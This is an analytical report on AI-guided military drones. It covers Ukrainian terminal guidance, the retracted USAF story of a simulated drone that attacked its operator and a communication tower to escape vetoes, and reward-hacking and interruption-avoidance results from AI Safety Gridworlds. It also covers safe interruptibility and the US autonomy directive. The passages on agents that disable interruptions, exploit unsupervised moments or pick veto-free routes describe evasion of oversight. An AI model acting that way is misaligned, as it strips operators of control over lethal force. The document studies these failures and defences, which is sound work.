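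Swarmer, which writes software for groups of drones, is a more plausible candidate for using RL. The company claims more than 100,000 combat missions since April 2024 and says that the data helps it replicate the performance of advanced pilots. Copying pilots suggests imitation learning, a supervised method in which software learns to reproduce recorded actions. Developers can refine such a policy with RL afterwards, so the claim does not show whether Swarmer uses RL. Helsing, which trained Centaur by self-play, supplies Ukraine with the HX-2, a strike drone that also uses AI. DW's *AI drones made in Germany see duty on Ukraine's front line* (2026) reports that soldiers tested it near Pokrovsk in March. Helsing's work on Centaur does not show that it trained the HX-2 the same way.

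Interceptor drones also use a mixture of methods. Shevchenko, in *Ukraine is testing AI-powered interceptor drones to combat ‘Shaheds’*, reports that the maker of one interceptor trained its system on more than 10,000 videos of real interceptions. RazomUA's *Drone Without a Pilot* describes another, with a guidance system from the Dutch company Fiducial Defense, that uses no neural networks. RazomUA presents that as an advantage where jamming affects GPS and analogue radio.

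RL has not been necessary, probably because conventional control works well once the drone has locked on. The software measures how far off course the drone is and corrects the error at once, so RL's strength in planning several moves ahead adds little. Ukrainian companies could still be using RL secretly, since they encrypt their software to make it hard to copy.

### What the hit rates measure

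The 80 percent figure that Makarchuk gave Hunder in 2024 was a forecast. CSIS later published a similar figure based on interviews. Velhan reports results from early users of the TFL-1, and Litnarovych quotes Azhnyuk's own estimate of the module's effect.

| Source | Without onboard guidance | With onboard guidance | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunder, 2024 | 30–50% for most units, as low as 10% for new pilots | About 80% | An official's estimate and forecast |
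| CSIS, 2025 | About 10–20% | About 70–80% | Interviews |
| Litnarovych, 2025 | Not stated | 2 to 4 times as effective | The manufacturer's claim |
| Velhan, trials | Not stated | 10 of 10 | First test launches |
| Velhan, combat | Not stated | About half of 20 | A drone pilot's account |

The combat result is the closest thing to a later measurement, and it is well below the forecast. If the true hit rate were 80 percent, a unit would get 10 or fewer hits in 20 strikes only about once in 400 series, and at 70 percent about once in 20 series. But these were the unit's first combat strikes with the module, and its crews may have improved since or chosen unusually difficult targets. A 50 percent hit rate is also no better than the top of Makarchuk's range for ordinary crews. Without a comparison group, the result cannot show how much the module helped.

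CSIS's figure comes from people in several Ukrainian military organisations and companies, who agreed on it. Their agreement is some evidence, but some of them make or use the equipment, and CSIS doesn't give a number of flights. The size of the gain also depends heavily on the baseline. A rise from 20 percent to between 70 and 80 percent is a gain of about 3.5 to 4 times, in line with CSIS's own summary, but from 10 percent it would be 7 to 8 times. CSIS also puts highly skilled pilots at 30 to 50 percent without guidance, so their gain would be between 1.4 and 2.7 times. The Decoder repeated the 70 to 80 percent figure in 2026 without adding new data.

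Azhnyuk's claim has the same problem, because a crew that hits more than 25 percent of the time cannot quadruple its hit rate. Defence Matters notes that nobody has published independent test data for the module.

Hit rates also depend on which flights are counted. A module that works only near the target cannot save a drone that crashes or loses its way earlier. If 60 percent of drones get close enough to lock on and 90 percent of those hit, the maker can truthfully report a 90 percent hit rate even though only 54 percent of all the drones launched hit. The definition of a hit can also vary. CSIS says current systems usually reach a tank or trench but may miss the part where a strike would destroy it.

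Jamming also makes hit rates harder to measure. The Christian Science Monitor quotes a supplier named Vovchuk as saying that heavy electronic warfare around valuable targets sometimes prevented his side from confirming strikes visually. Suppose a unit launches 100 drones and sees 40 hits and 20 misses, but loses the video feed from the other 40. The true hit rate could be anywhere from 40 to 80 percent, while counting only the flights with a known result would give 67 percent. The missing results come mostly from heavily jammed areas, where onboard guidance is supposed to matter most.

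Widespread buying does not prove the higher figures either, because even a small improvement would be worth paying for. According to Defence Matters, the module adds about 10 percent to the cost of a drone, so a crew that hits 40 percent of the time would recover that cost by reaching 44 percent.

Adoption may be slower than the makers of these systems hoped. Ukraine's Arms Monitor reports that Azhnyuk expected most front-line drones to have similar systems within six to nine months of September 2025. In October 2026, NPR reported that dozens of units were using the Lupynis, which is substantial but does not show that most drones have such a system.

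### When the link fails

Designers have to decide in advance what a drone should do when it stops receiving commands. Hunder reports that an ordinary FPV drone either falls or flies straight on. Others turn back to the last place where they had a stable signal, which seems safest because the pilot may regain control there. A Ukrainian officer told The Kyiv Independent that his unit had learned to exploit this response by jamming the drone until it turns back, stopping the jamming until it comes forward again, and repeating this until it runs out of fuel.

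A widely used guidance system called VGI-9 instead gives the pilot a cruise mode, which holds the drone's altitude, speed and direction until it has passed through the jamming. Terminal guidance completes the attack without a link to the pilot.

| What the drone does | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Falls | The flight ends soon after control is lost | Jamming alone defeats the drone |
| Turns back | The pilot may regain control | A jamming crew can trap it |
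| Holds its course | It may come out of the jammed area | It cannot respond to anything new in its path |
| Continues to a locked target | Jamming the link no longer stops the attack | Nobody can call it off while the link is down |
| Searches for a target itself | It needs no link at all | Software chooses what to attack |

An opponent can learn a predictable response, as with the radio that cycled through its channels. A drone that continues to its target avoids this weakness but gives up human supervision. If the pilot sees a civilian approaching after the drone has locked on, the defender's jammer may block the command to turn away.

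The longer a drone flies unsupervised, the more the scene can change after the pilot's last decision. At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone covers 500 metres in 18 seconds and 1,000 metres in 36. The scene can change even in that time, but the pilot's judgement is still recent. A 200-kilometre flight at the same speed would take two hours. An expert quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* warns that an error during an autonomous flight of that distance could make the drone a danger to friendly forces or civilians.

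### What is left for the operator

In most of the systems described publicly, a person still finds the target and commits the drone to the attack. In UNN's article, Irina Terekh, who heads the Ukrainian manufacturer Fire Point, distinguishes a human in the loop, who takes part in the critical decision, from a human on the loop, who watches the system carry out some stages itself and can intervene. Terekh says her company uses both, though she believes a human should make the final decision. Human-on-the-loop supervision depends on a link, so jamming can leave the drone unsupervised during the flight.

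Euromaidan Press' *One click from operator* reports the defence minister's statement that an interceptor automated 95 percent of an engagement with a Russian Shahed attack drone. The remaining 5 percent could be the click that authorises the attack, so figures like this can understate the importance of that decision.

Bondar is more cautious than the makers. According to Defense Daily, she said in late 2026 that technology for drones to operate with little or no human intervention still falls short of its promise. This is compatible with the high hit rates in her own report, because a drone can steer well for 500 metres without being able to choose a target or complete a mission. In an October 2026 interview with Independence Avenue Media, she named drones that can work without a link to the operator as a possible Ukrainian advantage.

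CSIS writes that ZIR, a Ukrainian guidance kit, can follow an uploaded mission to find and attack targets within a set zone without communication. Taken literally, that describes an autonomous weapon system, but this capability may still be under development. CSIS lists it among the developer's steps towards full autonomy and reports no combat use of it.

Some of Russia's Geran drones use a camera to steer towards a target that a pilot has selected, much as the Lupynis does. Verkkouutiset's *Venäjän drooneissa iso muutos* reports that Russia may already have used fully autonomous drones, citing a 2026 analysis from Bondar's think tank. Ukrainian specialists found that some Russian drones lacked the parts needed for remote control but had enough computing power for AI-based perception and decisions.

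The missing radio is good evidence that no pilot was steering those drones, but weaker evidence that they chose their own targets. A drone flying to fixed coordinates needs no radio either, and a powerful computer might only be matching images of the ground for navigation. To confirm that they did choose their own targets, investigators would have to recover the software or observe drones repeatedly attacking targets that nobody could have programmed in advance.

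Competition makes it harder to keep a person involved in the decision. Azhnyuk argued to NPR that Ukraine would lose if its enemy used AI to make decisions and Ukraine did not, because machines decide in microseconds while people take minutes, hours or days. This speed comparison applies better to planning and command than to a single strike. In his company's test, the pilot chose the target as part of normal flying. McAuliffe (2026), in *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, worries that battlefield incentives will end human targeting altogether. States disagree about whether to prohibit fully autonomous weapons, the subject of the Geneva talks.

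### Locking on to the wrong thing

Having a person choose the target protects others only if that person can see what the target is. Many FPV drones still send poor analogue video, and CSIS reports that new operators can learn the autonomous functions in 30 minutes to a day. Locking on from farther away makes the drone harder to stop, because the pilot can choose the target before jamming interferes, but it also gives the pilot less visual detail. Without extra zoom, a vehicle at 1,000 metres fills only a quarter of the image area it would fill at 500.

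ZIR can recognise civilian cars and minivans as well as tanks, but recognising a minivan does not establish who is inside or whether it is a lawful target. An expert told UNN that a drone can head for whatever most closely matches an image in its memory. Something in view will always match best, even if no real target is there, so the software needs a threshold below which it does not lock on. Raising that threshold reduces false matches but makes the software more likely to miss camouflaged vehicles. Software that can find a lost target again may also lock on to a similar vehicle nearby.

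CSIS is inconsistent about how well AI handles deception. It says AI can counter decoys and camouflage that fool the human eye, but also that inflatable tanks and false artillery confuse both algorithms and operators. Both claims can be true of different decoys at different times, since each side changes its methods. An engineer quoted by Velhan says reliable AI guidance is "extremely difficult", especially for recognising soldiers on foot without advanced optics.

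### A cable that keeps the pilot connected

Fibre-optic control solves the jamming problem without handing the last part of the flight to software. The drone unwinds a thin cable behind it, which carries the video and the pilot's commands as light, so radio jamming cannot break the connection. The pilot can watch the target until impact, change course or abandon the attack, and usually see whether the drone hit. However, the cable limits the drone's range, adds weight and can snag or break.

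Azhnyuk argues in EMPR's *Ukraine Unveils AI FPV Drone That Hits Without Signal* that autonomous drones are becoming a real alternative to fibre-optic ones. He says fibre is in short supply, and autonomous drones are cheaper and can work at longer distances. He sells the competing product, so his comparison needs independent support. A shortage would still give units a practical reason to switch. The price of cable may then partly determine whether a pilot can still call off an attack in its last seconds.

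## The story of the simulated drone that attacked its operator

In Ukraine, enemy jamming is the main reason a pilot may be unable to call off an attack. In May 2023 a US Air Force colonel described another possible reason, a drone that had learned to stop its own operator from giving it orders. News sites and social media reported that this had happened in a real simulation, but there is no evidence that anyone ran one, and the colonel withdrew the claim about ten days later. The incentive he described is still easy to reproduce on paper, and at least one simple RL agent has responded to a similar incentive.

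### What Colonel Hamilton said

Tucker Hamilton, the Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, spoke at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference held in London on 23 and 24 May. He had worked on the F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system and was involved in flight tests of autonomous F-16s.

*Highlights from the RAeS Future Combat Air & Space Capabilities Summit*, written by Robinson and Bridgewater for the Royal Aeronautical Society, reported Hamilton's talk. In his account, a simulated drone had to find and destroy surface-to-air missile sites, and a human gave the final decision on each strike. The drone earned points for destroying sites, but the operator sometimes refused permission, so it killed the operator. When the trainers deducted points for killing the operator, the drone instead destroyed the communication tower that carried the operator's orders.

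On 1 June DroneXL (2023) presented the story as a recent US military simulation, and extracts from the society's report spread on Twitter. Channel 4's fact-check *AI-Controlled Drone Goes Rogue, ‘Kills’ Human Operator in USAF Simulated Test*, which uses a viral headline as its title, points out that nobody had claimed a real operator died.

On 2 June, the society added a correction in which Hamilton said that he "mis-spoke" and that the story was a thought experiment from outside the military. Ann Stefanek, an Air Force spokesperson, told Navy Times (2023) that the service had conducted no such simulation. She also said his comments were probably "taken out of context". *USAF Calls Killer-AI Report ‘Anecdotal’* (Defense One, 2023) also reported this explanation. Hamilton's explanation that he misspoke fits the record better, because the society quoted him as saying "We were training it in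 simulation", which describes an experiment in any context.

The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator Was* raised the possibility that headquarters might not know about an obscure test at Hamilton's base. That possibility weakens Stefanek's denial, but Hamilton himself also says the Air Force has never tested an armed AI in this way, real or simulated. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* (2023) found no evidence that this simulation took place, though it could not check every simulation the Air Force may have run or establish who came up with the thought experiment.

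Hamilton also said in his correction that the Air Force would not need to run the experiment to see that the outcome was plausible. That claim does not depend on whether the simulation happened.

### The arithmetic of a veto

The story leaves out how the veto worked. The War Zone asked how a drone that needed human approval for a strike could attack its operator without that approval. The story makes sense only if the drone could fire unless someone told it not to, because if it had needed approval for every shot, destroying the tower would have stopped it from earning points.

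Suppose a drone of this kind earns 10 points for each target it destroys, and the operator vetoes four of the ten targets. A drone that obeys destroys six and earns 60 points, while one that escapes the veto destroys all ten and earns 100.

| What the drone does | Penalty that applies | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Obeys the vetoes | None | 60 |
| Attacks the operator | None | 100 |
| Attacks the operator | 30 | 70 |
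| Attacks the operator | 50 | 50 |
| Destroys the tower | None, because the penalty covers only the operator | 100 |

A penalty for escape works only if it exceeds 40 points and covers every way of escaping. The trainers in Hamilton's story may have set a large enough penalty, but they did not cover every way of escaping. The threshold also changes with the mission. If the operator vetoed six targets, escaping would gain the drone 60 points, so a penalty of 50 would be too small. If the scoring software detected only half of all escapes, the penalty in the original example would have to exceed 80.

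Raising the penalty to 1,000 points would deter the drone from every escape the designers had listed. To cover escapes they had not listed, they could penalise any loss of contact, whatever the cause. But the drone would then also lose points when hills or enemy jammers blocked the signal, and might learn to stay close to its operator instead of attacking targets.

A simpler correction is to award points only for targets the operator has approved. An obedient drone still earns 60 points, and one that silences its operator can earn no more. Hamilton's drone therefore had a badly specified reward, which gave the highest score to behavior its designers did not want. The mistake is easy to see and correct in this example, but it may not be in a reward with many terms.

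### Agents that exploited a bad reward

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) describes small test worlds, on grids of at most 10 by 10 cells, built to study such mistakes. In one, a boat is meant to sail clockwise round a track and earns 3 points each time it enters a marked cell in that direction. The researchers trained two RL algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, and both learned to move back and forth over a marked cell without completing laps. The test is based on a fault other researchers had found in the video game CoastRunners.

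Another of these worlds closely resembles Hamilton's story. An agent has to pass through a corridor where, half the time, an interruption stops it for the rest of the run. It can take a longer path over a button that disables the interruption. A2C learned to use the button, but Rainbow did not. In a third world, a supervisor who is present in half the runs deducts 30 points if the agent takes a forbidden shortcut. Both algorithms learned to take the shortcut when the supervisor was absent.

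These agents were tiny networks in artificial worlds, where the experimenters had deliberately placed the button for them to find. The results show that an ordinary learning algorithm can acquire the behaviour, but they don't show that a drone is likely to.

More recent evidence from real drones shows a milder version of this problem. TU Delft's early racing policy flew fast, as the reward intended, but it overheated and damaged its motors, which the reward did not account for. The team noticed because the motors got hot. A fault that appears only when an operator refuses a target would be harder to notice in tests where the operator rarely refuses.

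### Paying the drone for obeying

One proposed remedy is to give the agent back the reward it loses when it is interrupted. Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), credit the idea to a paper that Armstrong published the year before. In the example, the drone would receive 10 points for each vetoed target it left alone. It would then earn 60 + 40 = 100 points by obeying, the same as by escaping, and would have no reason to prefer either. Even a one-point penalty for escape would make obedience the higher-scoring choice, whereas the original scoring required a penalty of more than 40 points.

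Indifference fails if the compensation is slightly wrong. At 9 points per veto, obedience scores 96 and escape again scores higher. Compensation can also be too high. If the drone destroys only 70 percent of the targets it attacks, an attack is worth 7 points on average. If each veto still gives 10, obedience scores 82 and escape scores 70. The drone then gains from being vetoed, and could learn to pick targets that its operator is likely to refuse, such as those near houses.

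*Enter the Matrix* (2017) proposes a way to avoid the calculation. When someone interrupts the agent, the software switches it to a virtual world where it appears to continue its task and keeps earning reward. The compensation is then right as long as the virtual world is accurate, so the simulation-to-reality gap is still a problem.

Even exact compensation only makes the drone indifferent between obeying a veto and escaping it. Escape becomes slightly worse if the drone has to make a detour to reach the tower, and slightly better if ignoring the veto shortens its route. An indifferent drone also has no reason to keep its radio link working.

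### Safe interruptibility

Orseau and Armstrong instead change what the agent learns from an interruption. In their example, a robot earns more reward for carrying boxes in from outside than for sorting them indoors. When it rains, which is half the time, a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside. The robot loses reward each time, so it learns to stay indoors, although nobody intended to teach it that.

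They therefore treat an interruption as a temporary change of policy, outside the task itself. In state s, the agent chooses action a with probability:

$$\pi_{\text{int}}(a \mid s) = \theta\, I(s)\, \pi_{\text{stop}}(a \mid s) + \bigl(1 - \theta\, I(s)\bigr)\, \pi(a \mid s)$$

Here π is the agent's own policy, π_stop is the policy it must follow when interrupted, I(s) is the probability that the situation calls for an interruption, and θ is the probability that the agent complies once it receives the order. A policy is safely interruptible if, despite past interruptions, it ends up behaving as if none would occur again. The agent then gains nothing by preventing interruptions.

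Whether this happens depends on the learning algorithm. Q-learning and a related algorithm called Sarsa both move their estimate for an action towards a target value:

$$\text{Q-learning: } r_t + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s_{t+1}, a') \qquad \text{Sarsa: } r_t + \gamma\, Q(s_{t+1}, a_{t+1})$$

Q-learning estimates value using the best action available in the next state, even if a veto prevents it, while Sarsa uses the action the agent actually takes next, including one forced by a veto. Suppose a target is worth 10 points, vetoes stop 40 percent of attacks, and the agent loses 2 points if it disables the veto first, leaving a net 8. With the veto in place, the estimated value of reaching the target is 10 points under Q-learning but 6 under Sarsa, so disabling the veto looks like a gain only under Sarsa.

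Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible under certain conditions, and that Sarsa becomes safely interruptible if it learns from the action its own policy would have chosen. They prove a weaker version of this result for an idealised agent that can learn any deterministic, computable environment, so ability alone does not make an agent resist interruption. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, found the same divide more generally, with some common algorithms ignoring changes to their actions and others learning to avoid changes that reduce their reward.

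The effect of a veto can also depend on which action the software records. Rainbow, which is based on Q-learning, ignored the button only after Leike and colleagues made it record the action that the interruption imposed. If the software instead records the action the agent proposed, a vetoed attack counts as an attack that earned nothing, so vetoes do lower the estimate.

The guarantee has several limits for a drone:

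- It describes what happens after unlimited learning in a world where the agent can always get from any state to any other. A drone that has crashed cannot.
- θ has to start below 1 and rise towards it, because constant interruption could stop the agent from exploring. The agent must therefore sometimes ignore the order while it learns, which is acceptable in a simulator but not with a live weapon.
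- Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether every algorithm can have this property, and name policy-search methods as a doubtful case. PPO, which trained Swift, is one of these methods.

A more basic problem is that Orseau and Armstrong assume the reward is correct. In the veto example it is wrong, because it gives points for targets the operator does not want attacked. A safely interruptible drone would learn nothing from the vetoes about which targets to avoid. On every mission it would set out to attack all ten targets, and the operator would have to stop it four times.

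Freezing the policy after training solves part of the problem, because a policy trained without vetoes cannot later learn to avoid them. But such a policy would also try to attack every target.

### Keeping the veto out of the policy's reach

Designers can also let the policy fly the drone while a separate device controls the weapon and keeps it locked until it receives an authenticated approval for a particular target. Another check could block any shot towards friendly positions, much as run-time assurance enforces an altitude floor. The War Zone asked why the drone in the story lost points for attacking its own side when geofencing could have prevented such attacks. For a real weapon, a lock is better than a penalty because it works no matter how many points a shot would earn.

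The policy can still affect the veto indirectly, because it controls where the drone flies. Suppose the drone may fire unless vetoed, and a ridge blocks the operator's radio signal near some of the targets. If the simulator models the ridge, routes behind it will earn more points on average because vetoes can't reach the drone there, and training will favour those routes. The drone would avoid the veto without attacking its operator, and an observer might notice only an odd choice of route.

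Requiring approval for each shot removes that incentive, since a drone behind the ridge could not get approval to fire. But the operator usually decides from the drone's own video. A policy that earns points for approved strikes could learn to approach from angles that make approval more likely, including ones that hide a house next to the target. Designers can reduce this risk by giving the operator a second source of information, such as another drone.

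### Could a flight policy do any of this?

Several specialists doubted the story from the start. In DefenseScoop's *What the Pentagon can learn from the saga of the rogue AI-enabled* (2023), Paul Scharre, who helped develop Pentagon policy on autonomous systems, says RL agents often do surprising things, usually because they follow instructions literally or find a flaw in the reward, and rarely because they understand the situation and turn on their controllers. He gives the example of a program that learned to pause Tetris just before losing. Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, doubts that the episode could have happened as described and says the Pentagon's review process would have caught it.

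Swift's narrow flight policy supports their view. It could only set thrust and rates of turn, had no model of an operator, and could harm one only by crashing into them. For a drone to learn the behavior Hamilton described, the programmers would have to include the operator and the tower in the simulator as things it could destroy. They would also have to let it fire at them, make the vetoes stop afterwards, and run enough trials for it to find the sequence by chance.

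Having no action that can affect the operator is much better protection than having no model of the operator. A2C learned to use the button without any concept of a supervisor, just by trying the longer path often enough to find that it earned more reward. The sceptics are therefore right about today's flight policies, but their argument weakens as designers let one policy control more. A policy that chose routes, targets and weapons, and trained in a detailed simulation of both sides' forces, would have many more ways of affecting its own operator.

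Michael Horowitz, then a Pentagon policy official, told DefenseScoop that the thought experiment should increase public confidence because it showed the department considering dangers early. The thought experiment is some evidence that officers think about the problem, but it does not show that any particular drone is free of the problem. A useful test would count how often a trained policy loses contact with its operator when vetoes are common and when they are rare. If it lost contact clearly more often when vetoes were common, that would suggest the policy had learned to avoid them.

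### When the veto never arrives

A jammed link can produce the same result even when the reward has no fault. Jamming cuts the drone off from its operator, as the attack on the tower did in the story, so even a drone that obeys every order it receives carries on because no order reaches it. Compensation and safe interruptibility do not help. Orseau and Armstrong's θ applies only after someone has pressed the button or a digitally signed message has arrived. Signatures let the drone reject forged orders but do not help real ones get past the jamming.

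What matters then is what the drone does in silence. With the same ten targets, and assuming it hits everything it attacks, the results are:

| Rule | Link working | Link fully jammed |
|---|---|---|
| Fire unless vetoed | 6 approved targets destroyed | All 10 destroyed, including the 4 the operator would have vetoed |
| Hold fire unless approved | 6 approved targets destroyed | None destroyed |

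The two rules give identical results until the link fails, so a test with a good radio connection won't show any difference between them. The second rule preserves the operator's decision but lets a jammer defeat the drone. Terminal guidance in Ukraine is meant to overcome this weakness.

Designers can compromise by letting the operator approve a target before the link fails and making the approval expire. A 30-second approval would cover the 500-metre terminal guidance used in Ukraine, but the operator still could not stop the attack during that time.

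## The US directive on autonomy in weapons and its revision

Policy as well as engineering determines whether an armed drone holds fire or carries on when its radio link fails. In the United States the main policy is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), which sets out how the armed forces must design, test and approve weapons with autonomous functions. The department first issued the directive in 2012 and reissued it in January 2023. In June 2026 President Trump ordered another revision within 90 days, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published one by early December. The 2023 text is therefore still the best public guide to how the rules apply to learned navigation and adaptive jamming.

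The directive's categories depend on who selects the target, so a neural network and a hand-written program that do the same job fall into the same category. An autonomous weapon selects its own targets once activated, while a semi-autonomous one engages only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. Terminal guidance to a target the pilot has locked on to, as used in Ukraine, is semi-autonomous. So is software that points out possible targets or times a shot at a target the operator has chosen. If Centaur were an American system, its firing cues to the Gripen's pilot would probably count as semi-autonomous too.

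### What "appropriate levels of human judgment" requires

Weapons in both categories must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate". Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* reports that the United States said at the United Nations in 2016 that this vagueness was deliberate, because the right level changes with the weapon's operating environment.

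The phrase does not require a person to approve each shot. A commander can also exercise judgement before launch, by choosing the weapon, area, time limit and kind of target. Michael Horowitz, whose Pentagon office oversaw the 2023 revision, told reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense.

Commanders can exercise this judgement only as well as they can predict what the weapon will do. The directive therefore requires appropriate technologies that relevant personnel can audit and explain, and an interface that shows which actions the system will perform and which it leaves to the operator. A learned policy can meet the interface rule, but it is hard to trace why a neural network selects one target over another. The directive again uses the word "appropriate", so the rule on technologies does not exclude neural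 networks, and the directive does not specify how good an explanation has to be.

### When the weapon cannot keep within its limits

The directive's most concrete rule for contested airspace is that a weapon must complete each engagement within a period and an area that match the commander's and operator's intentions. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or get further input from the operator before continuing.

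Suppose an operator approves an attack within a valley for the next ten minutes, and a headwind delays the drone until the eleventh minute. If the link works, the operator can extend the approval. If jamming has cut the link, the drone has to break off. The directive does not require a drone to hold fire whenever its link fails, since a drone still within its limits may continue without contact. This is closer to the compromise in which an operator approves a target in advance and the approval expires.

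The rule works only if the drone has its correct position, so a false satellite position can defeat it, just as it can defeat a geofence. The directive's glossary lists jamming, spoofing, decoys and degraded communications among the causes of failure, and developers must minimise the probability and consequences of failures. According to the glossary, this means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still carrying out the mission, but it gives no figure for those levels.

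Testing must also provide sufficient confidence that the weapon works in realistic conditions against adaptive adversaries who take practicable countermeasures. On a plain reading, a policy trained by RL would not meet this standard just by performing well against opponents that follow fixed rules, as most did in the published simulations. Testers would need an opposing team that could study the drone, change tactics and try again.

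### Two senior reviews

An autonomous weapon needs approval from senior officials twice unless an exemption applies. The officials check different things at each stage.

| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Officials who must approve | Under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
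| Human judgement | The design makes it possible | Demonstrations with the real interface, training and doctrine confirm it |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests, including enemy action | Tests have assessed the system under those conditions |
| Correcting faults | The design minimises failures | Tests show that engineers can reprogram the system quickly enough |
| Monitoring | No separate requirement | Staff can identify changes in surroundings, data and use that might cause failures |
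| Law | Preliminary legal review | Completed legal review |

Fielding means operational use, which includes sending a prototype into combat but not a test flight. The deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior reviews when there is an urgent military need, but the waiver does not cover the directive's separate rules on testing.

Four groups of weapons are exempt from senior review, the largest being semi-autonomous weapons. The second and third groups are autonomous weapons that attack equipment, such as incoming missiles or drones, under an operator's supervision. One of these groups defends bases and crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, and the other defends uncrewed vehicles on deployment. The fourth group covers non-lethal force and is the most relevant to jamming. Exempt weapons must still meet the requirements for testing, human judgement and legal review, and department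 guidance must require officials to document why an exemption applies.

It is hard to establish how the Pentagon uses these categories in practice. The department has disclosed little about which weapons it has considered under the directive, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*.

### An unarmed scout with a learned route planner

Paragraph 1.1.b excludes unarmed platforms, whether a person or software controls them. The developers of an unarmed scout that chooses its route with an RL policy therefore need no approval under the directive, however often they retrain the policy. The scout still has to comply with other rules, such as those on flight safety.

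That seems reasonable for the aircraft itself, since a bad route is most likely to lose the scout. But the scout's reports can contribute to an attack. If its position estimate is off by 300 metres, the coordinates it sends for a vehicle may be off by the same distance, and another drone may strike those coordinates.

CSIS argues that the directive should cover the software that collects such reports, assigns targets and directs weapons. Its proposed definition of an autonomous weapon system would include any software that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, even if it ran on a computer far from the drone. This fits the directive, which classifies systems by what they do. However, CSIS also describes the scope as any agent whose actions can lead to a kill or destruction, which is much broader and could include software that only plans routes or schedules refuelling.

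Fitting a warhead to the scout would bring the whole drone, including its route planner, under the directive. But if an operator still selected every target, the drone would be semi-autonomous and exempt from senior review. Learned navigation alone never triggers that review, so ordinary testing has to catch navigation errors, even though they can determine which vehicle a drone finds.

The directive also excludes munitions that an operator guides manually, including wire-guided ones. This exclusion appears to cover a fibre-optic drone that its pilot steers all the way to the target.

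### A drone with an adaptive jammer

The directive covers non-kinetic force, so a drone with a jammer may count as armed even if it carries no explosives. A jammer that chooses which emitters to attack, and how, would then seem to qualify as an autonomous weapon. However, paragraph 1.2.d(4) exempts autonomous weapons that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force to materiel (equipment). This exemption appears to cover much electronic attack, because radars and radios are equipment and jamming does not physically destroy them.

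The exemption from senior review applies only if the weapon also complies with DoDD 3000.03E, a separate directive on non-lethal weapons, and some jammers might not fit its terms. Officials could also decide that a particular jammer is not a weapon system at all, in which case it would not need senior review either. Under the autonomy directive, an exempt weapon still needs realistic testing, limits on time and area, and a way for operators to deactivate it. These requirements do not apply to equipment that is not a weapon system or to cyberspace capabilities, so a drone that broke into an opponent's network might face fewer rules than one that jammed it.

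The exemption relies on much the same reasoning as Tilghman's defence of autonomous jamming and has the same weakness, because non-lethal force can still endanger people who depend on the signal. However, the directive treats force used against an object that operators did not intend to target as an unintended engagement, so testers should look for interference with bystanders' equipment.

Removing the exemption would not necessarily solve the escalation problem. The criteria for senior review cover risks to non-targets and the consequences of failure, but not how an opponent might interpret the jamming. Senior officials might well raise that question anyway, since they are better placed than a test team to judge it.

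The exemption would no longer apply if the same system located a radar and then launched a missile at it without an operator's decision. The target would still be equipment, but the force would be kinetic and could kill the radar's crew.

### An armed drone with learned target selection

A drone that searches an area and attacks the targets its policy selects is an autonomous weapon. If it is meant for offensive use, none of the exemptions applies, so it needs both senior reviews. This is true even if an operator can stop it, because the exemptions for supervised weapons cover only defence.

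The directive defines a weapon as operator-supervised if its design lets an operator intervene and end an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs. Jamming can remove that ability during a mission without changing the design. A defensive drone could therefore keep its exemption even after its supervisor lost contact, leaving the limits on time and area as the main protection.

The boundary between autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons is least clear for groups of targets. An operator may select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks, and leave the weapon to find the group's members. A type of tank is too general to count as a specific target group. Just Security describes a swarm sent to attack a formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered, and it is unclear whether the swarm may hunt for them one by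 one.

The problem grows quickly with time. A tank moving at 40 kilometres an hour covers about 13 kilometres in 20 minutes, so the original tanks could be anywhere in an area of more than 500 square kilometres. The drones may be unable to tell them from other tanks of the same model. Training that gave the same reward for any tank would not teach a policy to distinguish them. The operator has then in effect selected a type of target, although the mission began with a specific group. A rule that the selection lapses after a set time, or once the group has dispersed, would be easier to test.

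A weapon also counts as semi-autonomous only if its developers do not intend it to work autonomously in any mode. Just Security cites the example of Anduril's Altius drones, which can carry out a whole mission but reportedly need an operator's final decision to attack. A change in software or operating procedure could remove that requirement. The directive addresses this by making commanders who use exempt weapons responsible for keeping them within the terms of the exemption, unless they obtain specific approval.

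### A policy retrained every week

Paragraph 1.2.c(2) of the directive requires new reviews if a weapon's algorithms, missions, environment, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ so substantially that the weapon falls outside what officials approved. The directive does not define "substantial".

Retraining can alter millions of weights, and the weights determine what the drone does, so it makes more sense to judge the change by its effect on behaviour. A developer could still argue that the algorithm is the same, because the training method and the structure of the network can stay unchanged. The reason for retraining may matter as much as its effect on behaviour. If an enemy introduces a new kind of jammer, the expected countermeasures have changed, and a drone retrained to resist it could need a new review even if it behaves almost as before.

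Reviewing every version would be impractical. A weapon retrained weekly would need 104 reviews a year, two for each of its 52 versions, and each review would require three senior officials. Officials could more practically approve the training method, the limits on the policy and the tests each version must pass. That approval would then cover new versions within those bounds. The directive's reference to the scope of earlier approvals leaves room for this. But tests designed around the first version may miss faults that first appear in later ones.

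Section 3 of the directive applies even when no senior review is necessary. After initial operational testing, every change to the system needs appropriate testing to confirm that critical safety features still work. Testers must also look for new operating states and for changes in how the system moves between states.

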